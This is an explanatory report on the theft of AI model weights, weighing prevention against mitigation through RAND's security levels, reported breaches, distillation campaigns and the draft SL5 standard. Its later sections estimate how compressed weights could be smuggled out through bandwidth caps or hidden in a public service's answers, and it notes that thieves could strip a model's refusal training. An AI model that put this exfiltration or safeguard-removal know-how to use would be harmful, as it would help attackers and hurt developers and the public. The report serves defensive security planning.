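# Preventing AI model theft or limiting its consequences: the case for each strategy

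## What is model theft, and what are the two ways to deal with it?

Model theft is the unauthorised copying of an artificial intelligence (AI) model's weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models on servers they control. Customers send requests to those servers and receive answers, but they never receive the weights. Someone who copies the weights out, which security specialists call exfiltration, no longer needs the company's permission or servers to use the model.

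A company can respond to this danger with prevention, which lowers the chance that anyone steals the weights, and with mitigation, which lowers the harm if someone does. Specialists disagree about how to divide effort between the two, largely because the most capable thieves are states, and it is unclear whether any company can keep a determined state out.

### Why a copied file is enough

The weights of a finished model are in effect a single computer file, as *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, points out. Getting that file is, for practical purposes, the same as having trained the model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent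 or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that rate, the money that trained GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Newer models have long overtaken both, but a thief still avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model.

A thief also needs the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and computing power to run the model. RAND does not expect the architecture to be much of an obstacle, because it is far less information than the weights, more employees have to know it, and a thief might work it out from the weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would handle AI-related threats, repeats a more cautious claim from RAND's work that in some but not all cases, the weights would let a malicious actor use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost.

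Weights are the asset a thief can use soonest, and also the one a company has the best chance of securing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a stolen training recipe helps only a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. Such know-how is also harder to guard than weights, since it can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Weights take up terabytes, and a company can confine them to a small number of servers.

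A stolen copy of a commercial model lacks many of the safeguards that keep the original from doing harm. Companies filter a model's inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for misuse, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The filters and monitoring typically run on the company's systems, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The copy does retain its training to refuse, because that is stored in the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove such safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale.

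The owner also cannot recall a stolen copy. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss these models in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence that experts from over 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has saved a copy can still run it and share it. A company can fix a flaw in a model on its own servers for every customer at once, but it cannot fix copies elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues argue that stolen weights would pose similar risks, potentially without any of the precautions that a developer takes before publishing. A stolen model might not spread as widely as a published one, since a state that stole it might prefer to keep it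 to itself, but the owner would have no control over whether it spread.

### Prevention and mitigation

Prevention covers any measure that makes a model's weights harder to steal. A company can encrypt the weights, reduce the number of staff with access to them, guard its data centres, vet its suppliers and limit how much data can leave the systems holding the model. RAND's 2024 study covers only prevention. It describes planning for the aftermath of a theft as important but out of scope, so mitigation has no equivalent of the detailed scales that RAND drew up for prevention.

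Mitigation takes in measures of very different kinds, and they fall due at different times.

- **Limits built into the model.** A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or train the model so that its safety properties survive further training by someone who holds the weights. The second aim goes by the name of tamper resistance. These decisions come before any theft, and honest customers live with them too.
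- **Response after a theft.** The company and its government try to establish what the thief took, warn the likely victims and hinder the use of the copy. *AI Emergency Preparedness* works through a scenario of this sort, in which a foreign state steals a highly capable model from an American developer.
- **Preparation of society.** People outside the AI company reduce the damage that a capable model can do in anyone's hands. Bengio and colleagues list examples such as finding and patching software weaknesses before an attack, keeping offline backups, and screening orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers notice dangerous sequences. They also report that little concrete evidence exists on how well such measures work against AI-related harms.

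The two strategies overlap somewhat. An alarm triggered by a large outflow of data may stop a theft partway through. If it sounds too late for that, it still alerts the company to the theft so that the company can begin to respond.

### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

Much of the discussion about prevention uses terms from RAND's 2024 study. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should hold off.

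| Attacker class | Resources behind one operation | Who this includes | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts |
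| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops criminal syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most standard state operations |
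| OC5 | 1,000 experts years ahead of public knowledge, working for years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states put first | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to stop most such operations |

OC5 attackers have a hundred times the budget of OC4 attackers, and RAND is less confident that they can be stopped. It defines SL4 as security that "can likely thwart" OC4 attackers, but SL5 only as security that could plausibly be claimed to thwart OC5 attackers. In 2024, RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Among other things, SL5 requires keeping weights on a completely isolated network except for production use.

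RAND built the levels from expert judgement. It interviewed some 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-in. The specialists helped to rate how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the method it protects against. Eight of the 38 methods were probably beyond the first three classes but within reach of states. A company that plans only for criminals and disloyal staff may therefore never have considered them.

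On these scales, strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a well-guarded server does not help if a less secure copy of the weights exists elsewhere. The feasibility ratings describe a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. If, for illustration, a system defeats 95 per cent of the operations of some class and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though they spread these over many targets.

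### Known thefts and leaks

Bengio and colleagues reported that, as of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented. The closest thing to one since then happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses.

Fireworks discovered on 6 October that someone was using its internal credentials. At first it reported no sign that the intruders had reached customers' models or datasets. A second intrusion followed on 24 October. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, the attackers entered through a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, ran their own program there, and obtained datasets and "other AI-related data". The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, reports more specifically that Fireworks confirmed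 unauthorised access to incomplete model weights belonging to some of its customers.

This breach reached model weights, but it falls well short of the theft that worries governments. The files were incomplete, and neither report mentions a leading company's unreleased model among them. The motive seems to have been money. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) reports that, according to Fireworks, the evidence pointed to a group engaged in "LLMjacking", which means stealing access to running models to use it or sell it on. This can be lucrative, and 林 cites research by Google's threat analysts and its security subsidiary Mandiant, who found fraudulent charges of up to $100,000 in a single day. But such a thief has only a login, which the victim can cancel. As far as public reporting shows, by early December 2026 nobody had stolen the complete weights of a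 frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability.

Weights have also leaked in other ways. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its language model LLaMA under strict conditions, and someone with authorised access posted the weights on a public internet forum, according to the security company Snyk. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked irreversibly. Its sources are press reports on LLaMA and on a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. The LLaMA case shows how hard a leak is to undo, but it is little evidence of how well companies guard models they share with nobody, because no outsider had to break into Meta.

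Other intrusions reached only code or correspondence. Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's model Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account, and from there reached OpenAI's private code repositories. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that the researchers disclosed the flaws, that OpenAI fixed them, and that the researchers received a $6,500 reward. Access to a company's code doesn't include access to its weights, but it gives a start to an intruder who wants to go further.

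The word "theft" also appears in arguments about distillation, which is training one model on another model's answers. A bill before the US Congress in 2026 that addressed distillation by Chinese developers was titled the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects that such discussions often assume that distillation is theft. A distiller never obtains the original model's weights and instead produces a different model with similar abilities, so securing the weights does not directly address distillation.

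The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that states have not stolen a model. Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most of the more advanced intruders go unnoticed for years. A state that had copied a frontier model would also have strong reasons to keep it secret. The lack of confirmed cases is better evidence about criminals, who tend to sell what they take or demand a ransom for it.

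### The disagreement over where to put the effort

Two participants in an online discussion in December 2024 set out the two positions on what AI developers should do once AI makes their own research ten times faster. One said that developers would then need SL5 protection for their weights, and soon afterwards for their research secrets. By SL5 the participant meant an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights within two years. The other, who had worked in formal security, replied that no known measures could protect a file in daily use for that long against such an opponent, and that companies would refuse the measures anyway. This second participant had no good alternative but leaned towards mitigating the harm after a theft, because they thought trying to persuade the key actors was futile. They also doubted that companies would do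 much about mitigation, because companies would first have to accept that their defences were likely to fail.

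## What could a thief do with a stolen model, and for how long?

The case for either strategy depends on how much harm a stolen model would do, which varies with who steals it and what they could have used instead. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its refusal training and run it in private. A theft therefore adds only what the stolen model can do beyond the best model the thief could otherwise get.

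### What each kind of thief would gain

Any thief would be able to use a stolen model without its developer's supervision. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes customers who misused the company's model Claude until Anthropic found them and banned their accounts. One customer, a consultant in Mali, used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the account did not affect it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

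**Criminals** could make money from a stolen model by using it for fraud, extortion and computer break-ins, or by selling access to it. Running a leading model takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, so running the model requires a group of specialised chips rather than a home computer. A criminal group could rent or hijack enough chips for its own attacks, but not enough to serve millions of customers.

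The attacks are cheap to run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into from end to end. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 at advertised prices. The same attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai).

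Criminals already have substitutes for a stolen model. Anthropic describes an extortion group that stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Open-weight models are also good enough for real attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes a test in which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A stolen frontier model would make criminals more dangerous only to the extent that it was more capable than tools like these.

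**Terrorists** might want a model's help with a biological or chemical weapon. They would need advice more than a large volume of output, so a single server might be enough. Safeguards currently make that advice harder to get. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A stolen copy would come without the company's filters, so terrorists would probably gain more from the missing safeguards than any other thief. They would still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

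Terrorists are also poorly placed to steal a model themselves. RAND's scale puts even well-resourced terrorist organisations at the same level as criminal syndicates, well below states. Terrorists are more likely to obtain a copy that someone else has stolen and failed to keep secure.

**A rival company** wants to catch up. It has the engineers to make full use of the weights and usually the chips to run them, though some rivals are short of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Openly selling a stolen model would risk exposure and lawsuits, so the company would more likely study the model and use it to train its own. The weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to create them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

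Most safeguards would matter little to such a thief, except those that protect the model against imitation. Claude, for instance, gives customers a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training another model than the full text that someone with the weights could read. The theft could save considerable time. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

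**A state** may want the model for espionage, military work or research, and it has the most to gain from secrecy. Anthropic could describe the targets and malware of a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations because the operators did much of their work through Claude. A state running its own copy would reveal nothing to an American company. A major power can find enough chips for an intelligence agency but may struggle to find enough for a large research programme, particularly if other governments try to deny it computing power.

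A state's copy could also leak. The more agencies and contractors that receive it, the more people can sell it, publish it or lose it to another intruder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a thief who cannot exploit a stolen research method might sell it to someone who can, and the same motive could apply to weights. No public case shows a state leaking a stolen model, so nobody can estimate this risk well. It matters because a leak could pass a model from the most capable thieves to the most reckless users. Terrorists could use a leaked copy to build a weapon even if the government that stole it would never have helped them.

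### How quickly the advantage fades

A stolen model loses its special value once anyone can download one as good. The usual way to estimate how long that takes is to check when a closed model first matched the score of today's best open-weight model. The latest such estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

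Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but the lag of open-weight models grows each day until a better one appears. Epoch AI put the mean lag between January and May 2026 at four months, using an index that combines many tests.

The lag seems to be even longer for hacking, which is among the abilities that most worry governments. In July 2026 AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months where the questions were secret, possibly because developers tune their models to the public tests. A lag of three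 months is therefore probably near the low end.

All these figures count from the day a closed model went on sale. Companies may reach the same scores earlier with models they keep private, as Raschka points out. Suppose a thief copies a model five months before its release, and open-weight developers match it three months after its release. The thief then starts eight months ahead of anything the public can download. If it takes two months to get the copy running and put it to use, six months of advantage remain:

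advantage = lead at the time of the theft − time needed to put the copy to use = 8 − 2 = 6 months

With the same two-month delay, a model stolen on the day of its release would give the thief only a one-month advantage. A model stolen two months after release would give none, because open-weight models would catch up before the thief had finished setting up. By this estimate, a company's unreleased models need protection far more than those it has been selling for some time.

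The calculation assumes that open-weight developers keep up their recent pace, which they might not. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the stolen model is the product of such a jump, the thief's advantage could last much longer.

Six months is also long enough to do lasting damage. A spy agency that steals documents from a ministry still has them after its hacking tools have become ordinary. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before everyone has the same abilities. A theft shortens that time, at least against the thief. The danger may continue after the thief's advantage ends, because by then many more people will have an equally capable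 model.

### Why the advantage might grow instead

The six-month figure treats the stolen model as a fixed tool. A thief who uses it to build a better one could stay ahead for longer. Let L be the thief's lead in months once the copy is running, and r the thief's speed of progress as a multiple of the open-weight developers' speed. After t months the lead is:

L + (r − 1) × t

If a thief never improves the stolen model (r = 0), a six-month lead over open-weight developers is gone after six months. If the thief progresses as fast as they do (r = 1), the lead stays at six months. If the stolen model speeds up the thief's research so that the thief progresses 1.5 times as fast (r = 1.5), the lead grows to nine months after six months. Open-weight developers would get the same boost once they had a model as good at research, and r might then fall back to 1, but the thief would keep the lead already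 gained.

Whether r can exceed 1 depends on how much AI speeds up AI research and how many copies the thief can run. Epoch AI argues that the companies with the most computing power can run more of the best models for their own research, which could widen their lead even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. In April 2026 it judged these gains perhaps noticeable but not decisive, but expected that to change within a few years.

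Epoch AI's argument is about companies that trained their own models, so it needs some adjustment to apply to thieves. A criminal group has neither the chips nor the staff for frontier research, so its advantage would fade as in the first calculation. A state or a large AI company might have both, but the victim would still have the original model and probably more chips to run it on. The thief could therefore widen its lead over the public without overtaking the victim. A thief short of chips would also gain less, because research experiments take a great deal of computing power. A growing lead is therefore a concern mainly with states and large rivals, and with models that are good at AI research.

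### Distillation

A rival can get some of a model's abilities without the weights by training on its answers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found and disrupted campaigns of this kind by seven developers based in China. They used fraudulent accounts or bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic gave volumes for five of the seven:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
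|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The other two were SenseTime, which bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax, which ran a resale service for American models through a shell company. Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and Alibaba used the results in three generations of its Qwen models. These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, though it says it attributes the campaigns with high confidence. The Next Web notes that Beijing has rejected similar claims made in a US intelligence advisory.

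Distillation, like theft, leaves the safeguards behind. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the copied answers contain little about either subject. The distilled model acquires general reasoning that it can apply to other subjects.

Epoch AI estimates, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold, which probably isn't enough to make up for a tenfold shortage. Distillation works less well when the student model is smaller. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, which solved 79.8 per cent of the problems from a mathematics competition, a student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 per cent. Models also develop much of their reasoning through trial and error, so a rival still has to build and run that kind of training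 itself.

Tests of the Chinese models fit this picture fairly well. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, towards the end of the period for which Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model significantly worse at hacking than the most recent frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that reliance on distillation may be the reason, although nobody has shown this directly.

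A developer may be able to match its rivals on a narrow skill while remaining well behind across the wider field. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu ran a campaign aimed specifically at the hacking abilities of American models. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 then scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known software weaknesses, ahead of both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But on Epoch AI's broader index of hacking ability, it was six to seven months behind.

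### Theft of research methods

A thief could also take the knowledge of how to build such models, which is far harder to contain than weights because it is in code, documents, messages and employees' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's security levels to this knowledge and, with the help of 20 experts, listed 44 ways it could leak. The experts rated leaks through people, such as careless talk and poor handling of staff departures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

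Some of the most important advances in AI, such as the attention mechanism behind today's language models, are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models. Stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately, while a stolen method can improve every later model the thief trains.

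Strictly protecting methods would intrude on daily work far more than protecting weights. At RAND's highest security level, staff could not work on the most sensitive methods from home, would face travel limits, and might have to live on site. RAND suggests that a company could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

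### Do the other routes make weights less worth protecting?

A determined competitor can already get much of what is in a model that has been on sale for several months, by distilling it and learning from a former employee how the company trained it. This somewhat weakens the case for strong security around the weights, because security is worth paying for only to the extent that it denies a thief something.

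The argument is much weaker for models the company has not released. Distillation requires a model's answers, and the public cannot query a private model. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public. Stolen methods could in time lead a rival to a similar model, but the rival would have to pay for the training and wait for it to finish. The weights are valuable to a developer short of chips because someone else has already used the computing power needed to train them. Leaks through staff don't make it safe to neglect the weights either. In its levels for protecting methods, RAND assumes that the company has already secured its weights to a suitable level, partly because a thief could learn some of the methods from the weights.

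While distillation is cheap and carries little risk, a rival has less reason to steal a model's weights. As companies get better at blocking distillation, theft becomes more attractive by comparison. Anthropic saw a similar shift on a small scale when Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model. After stronger safeguards blocked the attempt, Zhipu's staff switched to distilling an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Nothing suggests that they turned to theft. But if a company blocks distillation and leaves its weights poorly guarded, a rival with a state's help has good reason to try stealing them.

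## What would it take to stop a state from stealing a model?

States can attack a company in ways criminals rarely can. They can place an agent on its staff, tamper with equipment before delivery, or exploit software flaws only their agencies know about. In 2024 RAND considered it infeasible to use off-the-shelf products and standard practices to defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state. RAND's higher security levels therefore require changes to buildings, chips and working habits as well as software.

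### What separates SL3, SL4 and SL5

SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, while SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop states. Each level includes every measure from the levels below it. The table shows some of what each level adds.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | Central storage on dedicated machines | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | A completely isolated network, except for production use |
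| Use of weights | Only through software that makes copying hard | Confidential computing; special hardware for every outside connection | Strict limits on any connection to the isolated network |
| Buildings | Guards or locks at all times; sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | More guards; no personal devices near the weights | Supervision of everyone who enters |
| Staff | A programme to detect disloyal insiders | Occasional tests of employees' integrity | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |
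| Suppliers | Security that matches the company's own | Audits of the code on all hardware | Only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

A company at SL3 has to assume the attacker already has some access, perhaps as an employee. It lets fewer people reach the weights, and only through a narrow interface that makes copying difficult.

At SL4, the company stops relying on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. For example, the limit on outbound data must be built into the hardware so that an intruder who controls the server still cannot remove it. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and lets only a protected part of the chip read it. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use.

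At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running, so staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault.

The number of layers matters because an attacker has to get through all of them. If, for illustration, an attacker has an even chance of breaking each layer, two layers leave a 25 per cent chance of success, four leave about 6 per cent, and eight leave about 0.4 per cent. This holds only if the layers are independent. An attacker who bribed an administrator in control of three of the eight layers would have five left to break, and the chance of success would rise to about 3 per cent.

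### The draft SL5 standard

RAND listed measures for SL5 but did not design a working system. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a preliminary draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out more detailed requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025. About 100 people take part in its technical work, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators.

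The Task Force aims to give companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them adopt it within six months of deciding to. They would not have to work under SL5 conditions before then, but they would have to start preparing now, because secure buildings take years to construct and new chips take years to design. The first draft focuses on these slow preparations. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, put most leading companies at only around SL2 or SL3.

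SL5 facilities would fully protect only the models that a company trained inside them. If the company trained a model on ordinary servers and moved it in later, a state could have copied it before the move.

Staff would develop, train and use the most sensitive models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. The network could link several sites, including city offices, over encrypted lines. Each line would need two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one has a hidden flaw.

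Within this network, only machines in isolated "Weight Enclaves" could read the weights. Each enclave would occupy a single building and run only code that the company had tested and signed. Researchers could not write and run code there interactively, which would slow down people used to quick experiments. Work that doesn't need direct access to the weights could continue elsewhere in the network under looser rules.

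A hardware device would limit how much data could leave each enclave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices under physical protection. A thief working remotely would therefore have to get the weights out of the enclave and then off a network with no outside connection.

The facilities would follow the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive information. Walls, floor and ceiling would form an unbroken barrier, with no windows unless safety codes required them. Shielding would contain the faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off, because a state can extract information from them. Nobody could bring in a wireless device, and at least two authorised people would always have to be present.

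AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run models, normally work under the control of a host computer, so an intruder who takes over the host may be able to read the weights from the accelerator's memory. Under the draft, the weights would reach the accelerator encrypted, and only the accelerator could decrypt them. An intruder with full administrator rights on the host still could not read them.

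Current commercial chips fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the separation still depends on the host's processor, and chipmakers' security models leave out physical attacks. Current chips also can't stop an intruder from combining several permitted operations to leak data. AI companies can influence such features only while a chip is being designed, so they need to approach manufacturers years in advance.

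**Staff.** The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone would fill in a detailed background questionnaire modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company would also interview candidates for the two highest levels, along with their references. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Two people, at least one of them from the top level, would have to approve any operation on the weights.

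Thiergart argues that hiring only people with government clearances would not work, because the clearance process is too slow for the industry and a very high proportion of its technical staff are not US citizens.

**Suppliers.** The company would keep an inventory of its suppliers, assess them continuously, and use methods such as X-rays to check critical hardware for tampering. It would also hold new outside data in a separate area until the data passed screening, because text from the internet can contain instructions or patterns meant to corrupt a model that reads it.

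### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues name three main open questions, one of which is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. The company can use only sources it can lawfully access, while a state trying to steal the model may have years to recruit or place an agent. The draft suggests that a government could help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers.

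Another question is whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data and other inputs. The draft concedes that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, but it requires companies to use them and to fund research into better ones.

If a leading state can defeat even two encryption devices in a row, distant sites could exchange large amounts of data only on physical storage devices. Data centres that share a training run constantly exchange updates, so companies might have to stop splitting runs across sites or find a very different way to do it. The draft mentions exchanging updates once a day by courier as a speculative possibility.

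An appendix lists further gaps. Nobody has yet decided how low to set the caps on outbound data, and suitable chips may not arrive in time. It is also unclear how much a company's own certification of its buildings is worth compared with a government's.

### How much protection an outbound limit gives

The cap on outbound data is the part of the design whose effect is easiest to calculate. The time a file needs to leave is its size divided by the permitted rate:

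days = size in bits ÷ (bits per second × 86,400)

A 1-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits. With a limit of 1 megabit per second, a small fraction of the speed of an ordinary home connection, sending it out would take about 93 days. The table also shows a limit ten times lower, and the effect of first compressing the file to a sixteenth of its size.

| Outbound limit | Uncompressed | Compressed sixteenfold |
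|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 926 days | 58 days |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole permitted flow without anyone noticing. In practice, legitimate traffic takes up some of it, and monitoring might catch the theft partway through. A hardware cap works even if monitoring fails, but ten enclaves that hold the same model, each with the same limit, could together release it ten times as fast as one.

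To prevent a thief from getting a sixteenfold-compressed model out within two years, a company would have to limit outgoing data to about 8 kilobits per second. Text takes up so little space that this is enough to send nearly 2,900 people ten pages each per day. A company could give its researchers access to an unreleased model under such a limit, but it would be far too low for large numbers of AI agents that produce text around the clock.

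But a public service that sent ten pages a day to 100 million people would need about 280 megabits per second for the text alone, and a connection that large could carry out a 1-terabyte model in eight hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge the underlying assumption that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. Where that assumption is false, a company needs other controls.

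The draft avoids this problem by having no public service on the SL5 network. In 2025 Thiergart considered it an open question whether companies could run models for users at SL5. RAND allowed production use as an exception to complete isolation, but recommended developing new devices for it. These devices would resemble the tamper-resistant modules in which banks and other institutions keep cryptographic keys, and would answer requests without releasing their contents.

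RAND's experts disagreed sharply about outbound limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to it. Based on the calculation, both views could be right for different uses, since a limit that hardly affects a research team would shut down a consumer product.

### How far a thief could compress the weights

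The sixteenfold figure comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but they need the compressed model to work immediately. A thief could compress a model much further, because they could repair the damaged copy afterwards with some extra training.

Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights. They compressed it from the usual 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of its original training data. The retrained model scored 54.9 per cent on a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original. A model with random weights given the same retraining scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file. They report a sixteenfold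 reduction, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold.

The results for the larger Qwen2-7B were weaker. Its score fell from 70.5 to 65.5 per cent when it was compressed roughly fivefold, to 3 bits per weight, and to 48.5 per cent at 1.5 bits. However, it received only a twentieth as much retraining as the smaller model, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect that they are easier to compress. The weights of Llama-3-70B, which is ten times larger again, changed very little even at 160-fold compression, but nobody ran the compressed model to see whether it still worked.

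For a frontier model, sixteenfold compression is therefore a cautious planning assumption, not a measured result. It may also overstate how much further a thief could shrink the model, because companies often run models they have already compressed. If the 1-terabyte file holds 8 bits per weight, compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight shrinks it only sevenfold, and sending it out at 1 megabit per second would take about 13 days.

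Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft from a public service might take. They imagined an intruder who controls the server and smuggles out a model of 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes, by hiding the data in ordinary answers. Their highest estimates of how much an intruder could hide lead to these times:

| What the service sends to users | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
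| Text | About 6,000 days | About 190 days |
| Text and images | About 118 days | About 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | About 6 days | Under 5 hours |

A model's weights can be stolen much faster from servers that also send out images and sound, because these take up far more space than text. One remedy is to generate images and sound on separate servers, so that only text has to leave the servers that hold the language model's weights.

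The estimate assumes that the defender has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the intruder each day. Theft through text alone would then almost never succeed without compression, but would succeed about 83 per cent of the time with it. If the daily chance of detection were 1 per cent, theft with compression would succeed only about 15 per cent of the time.

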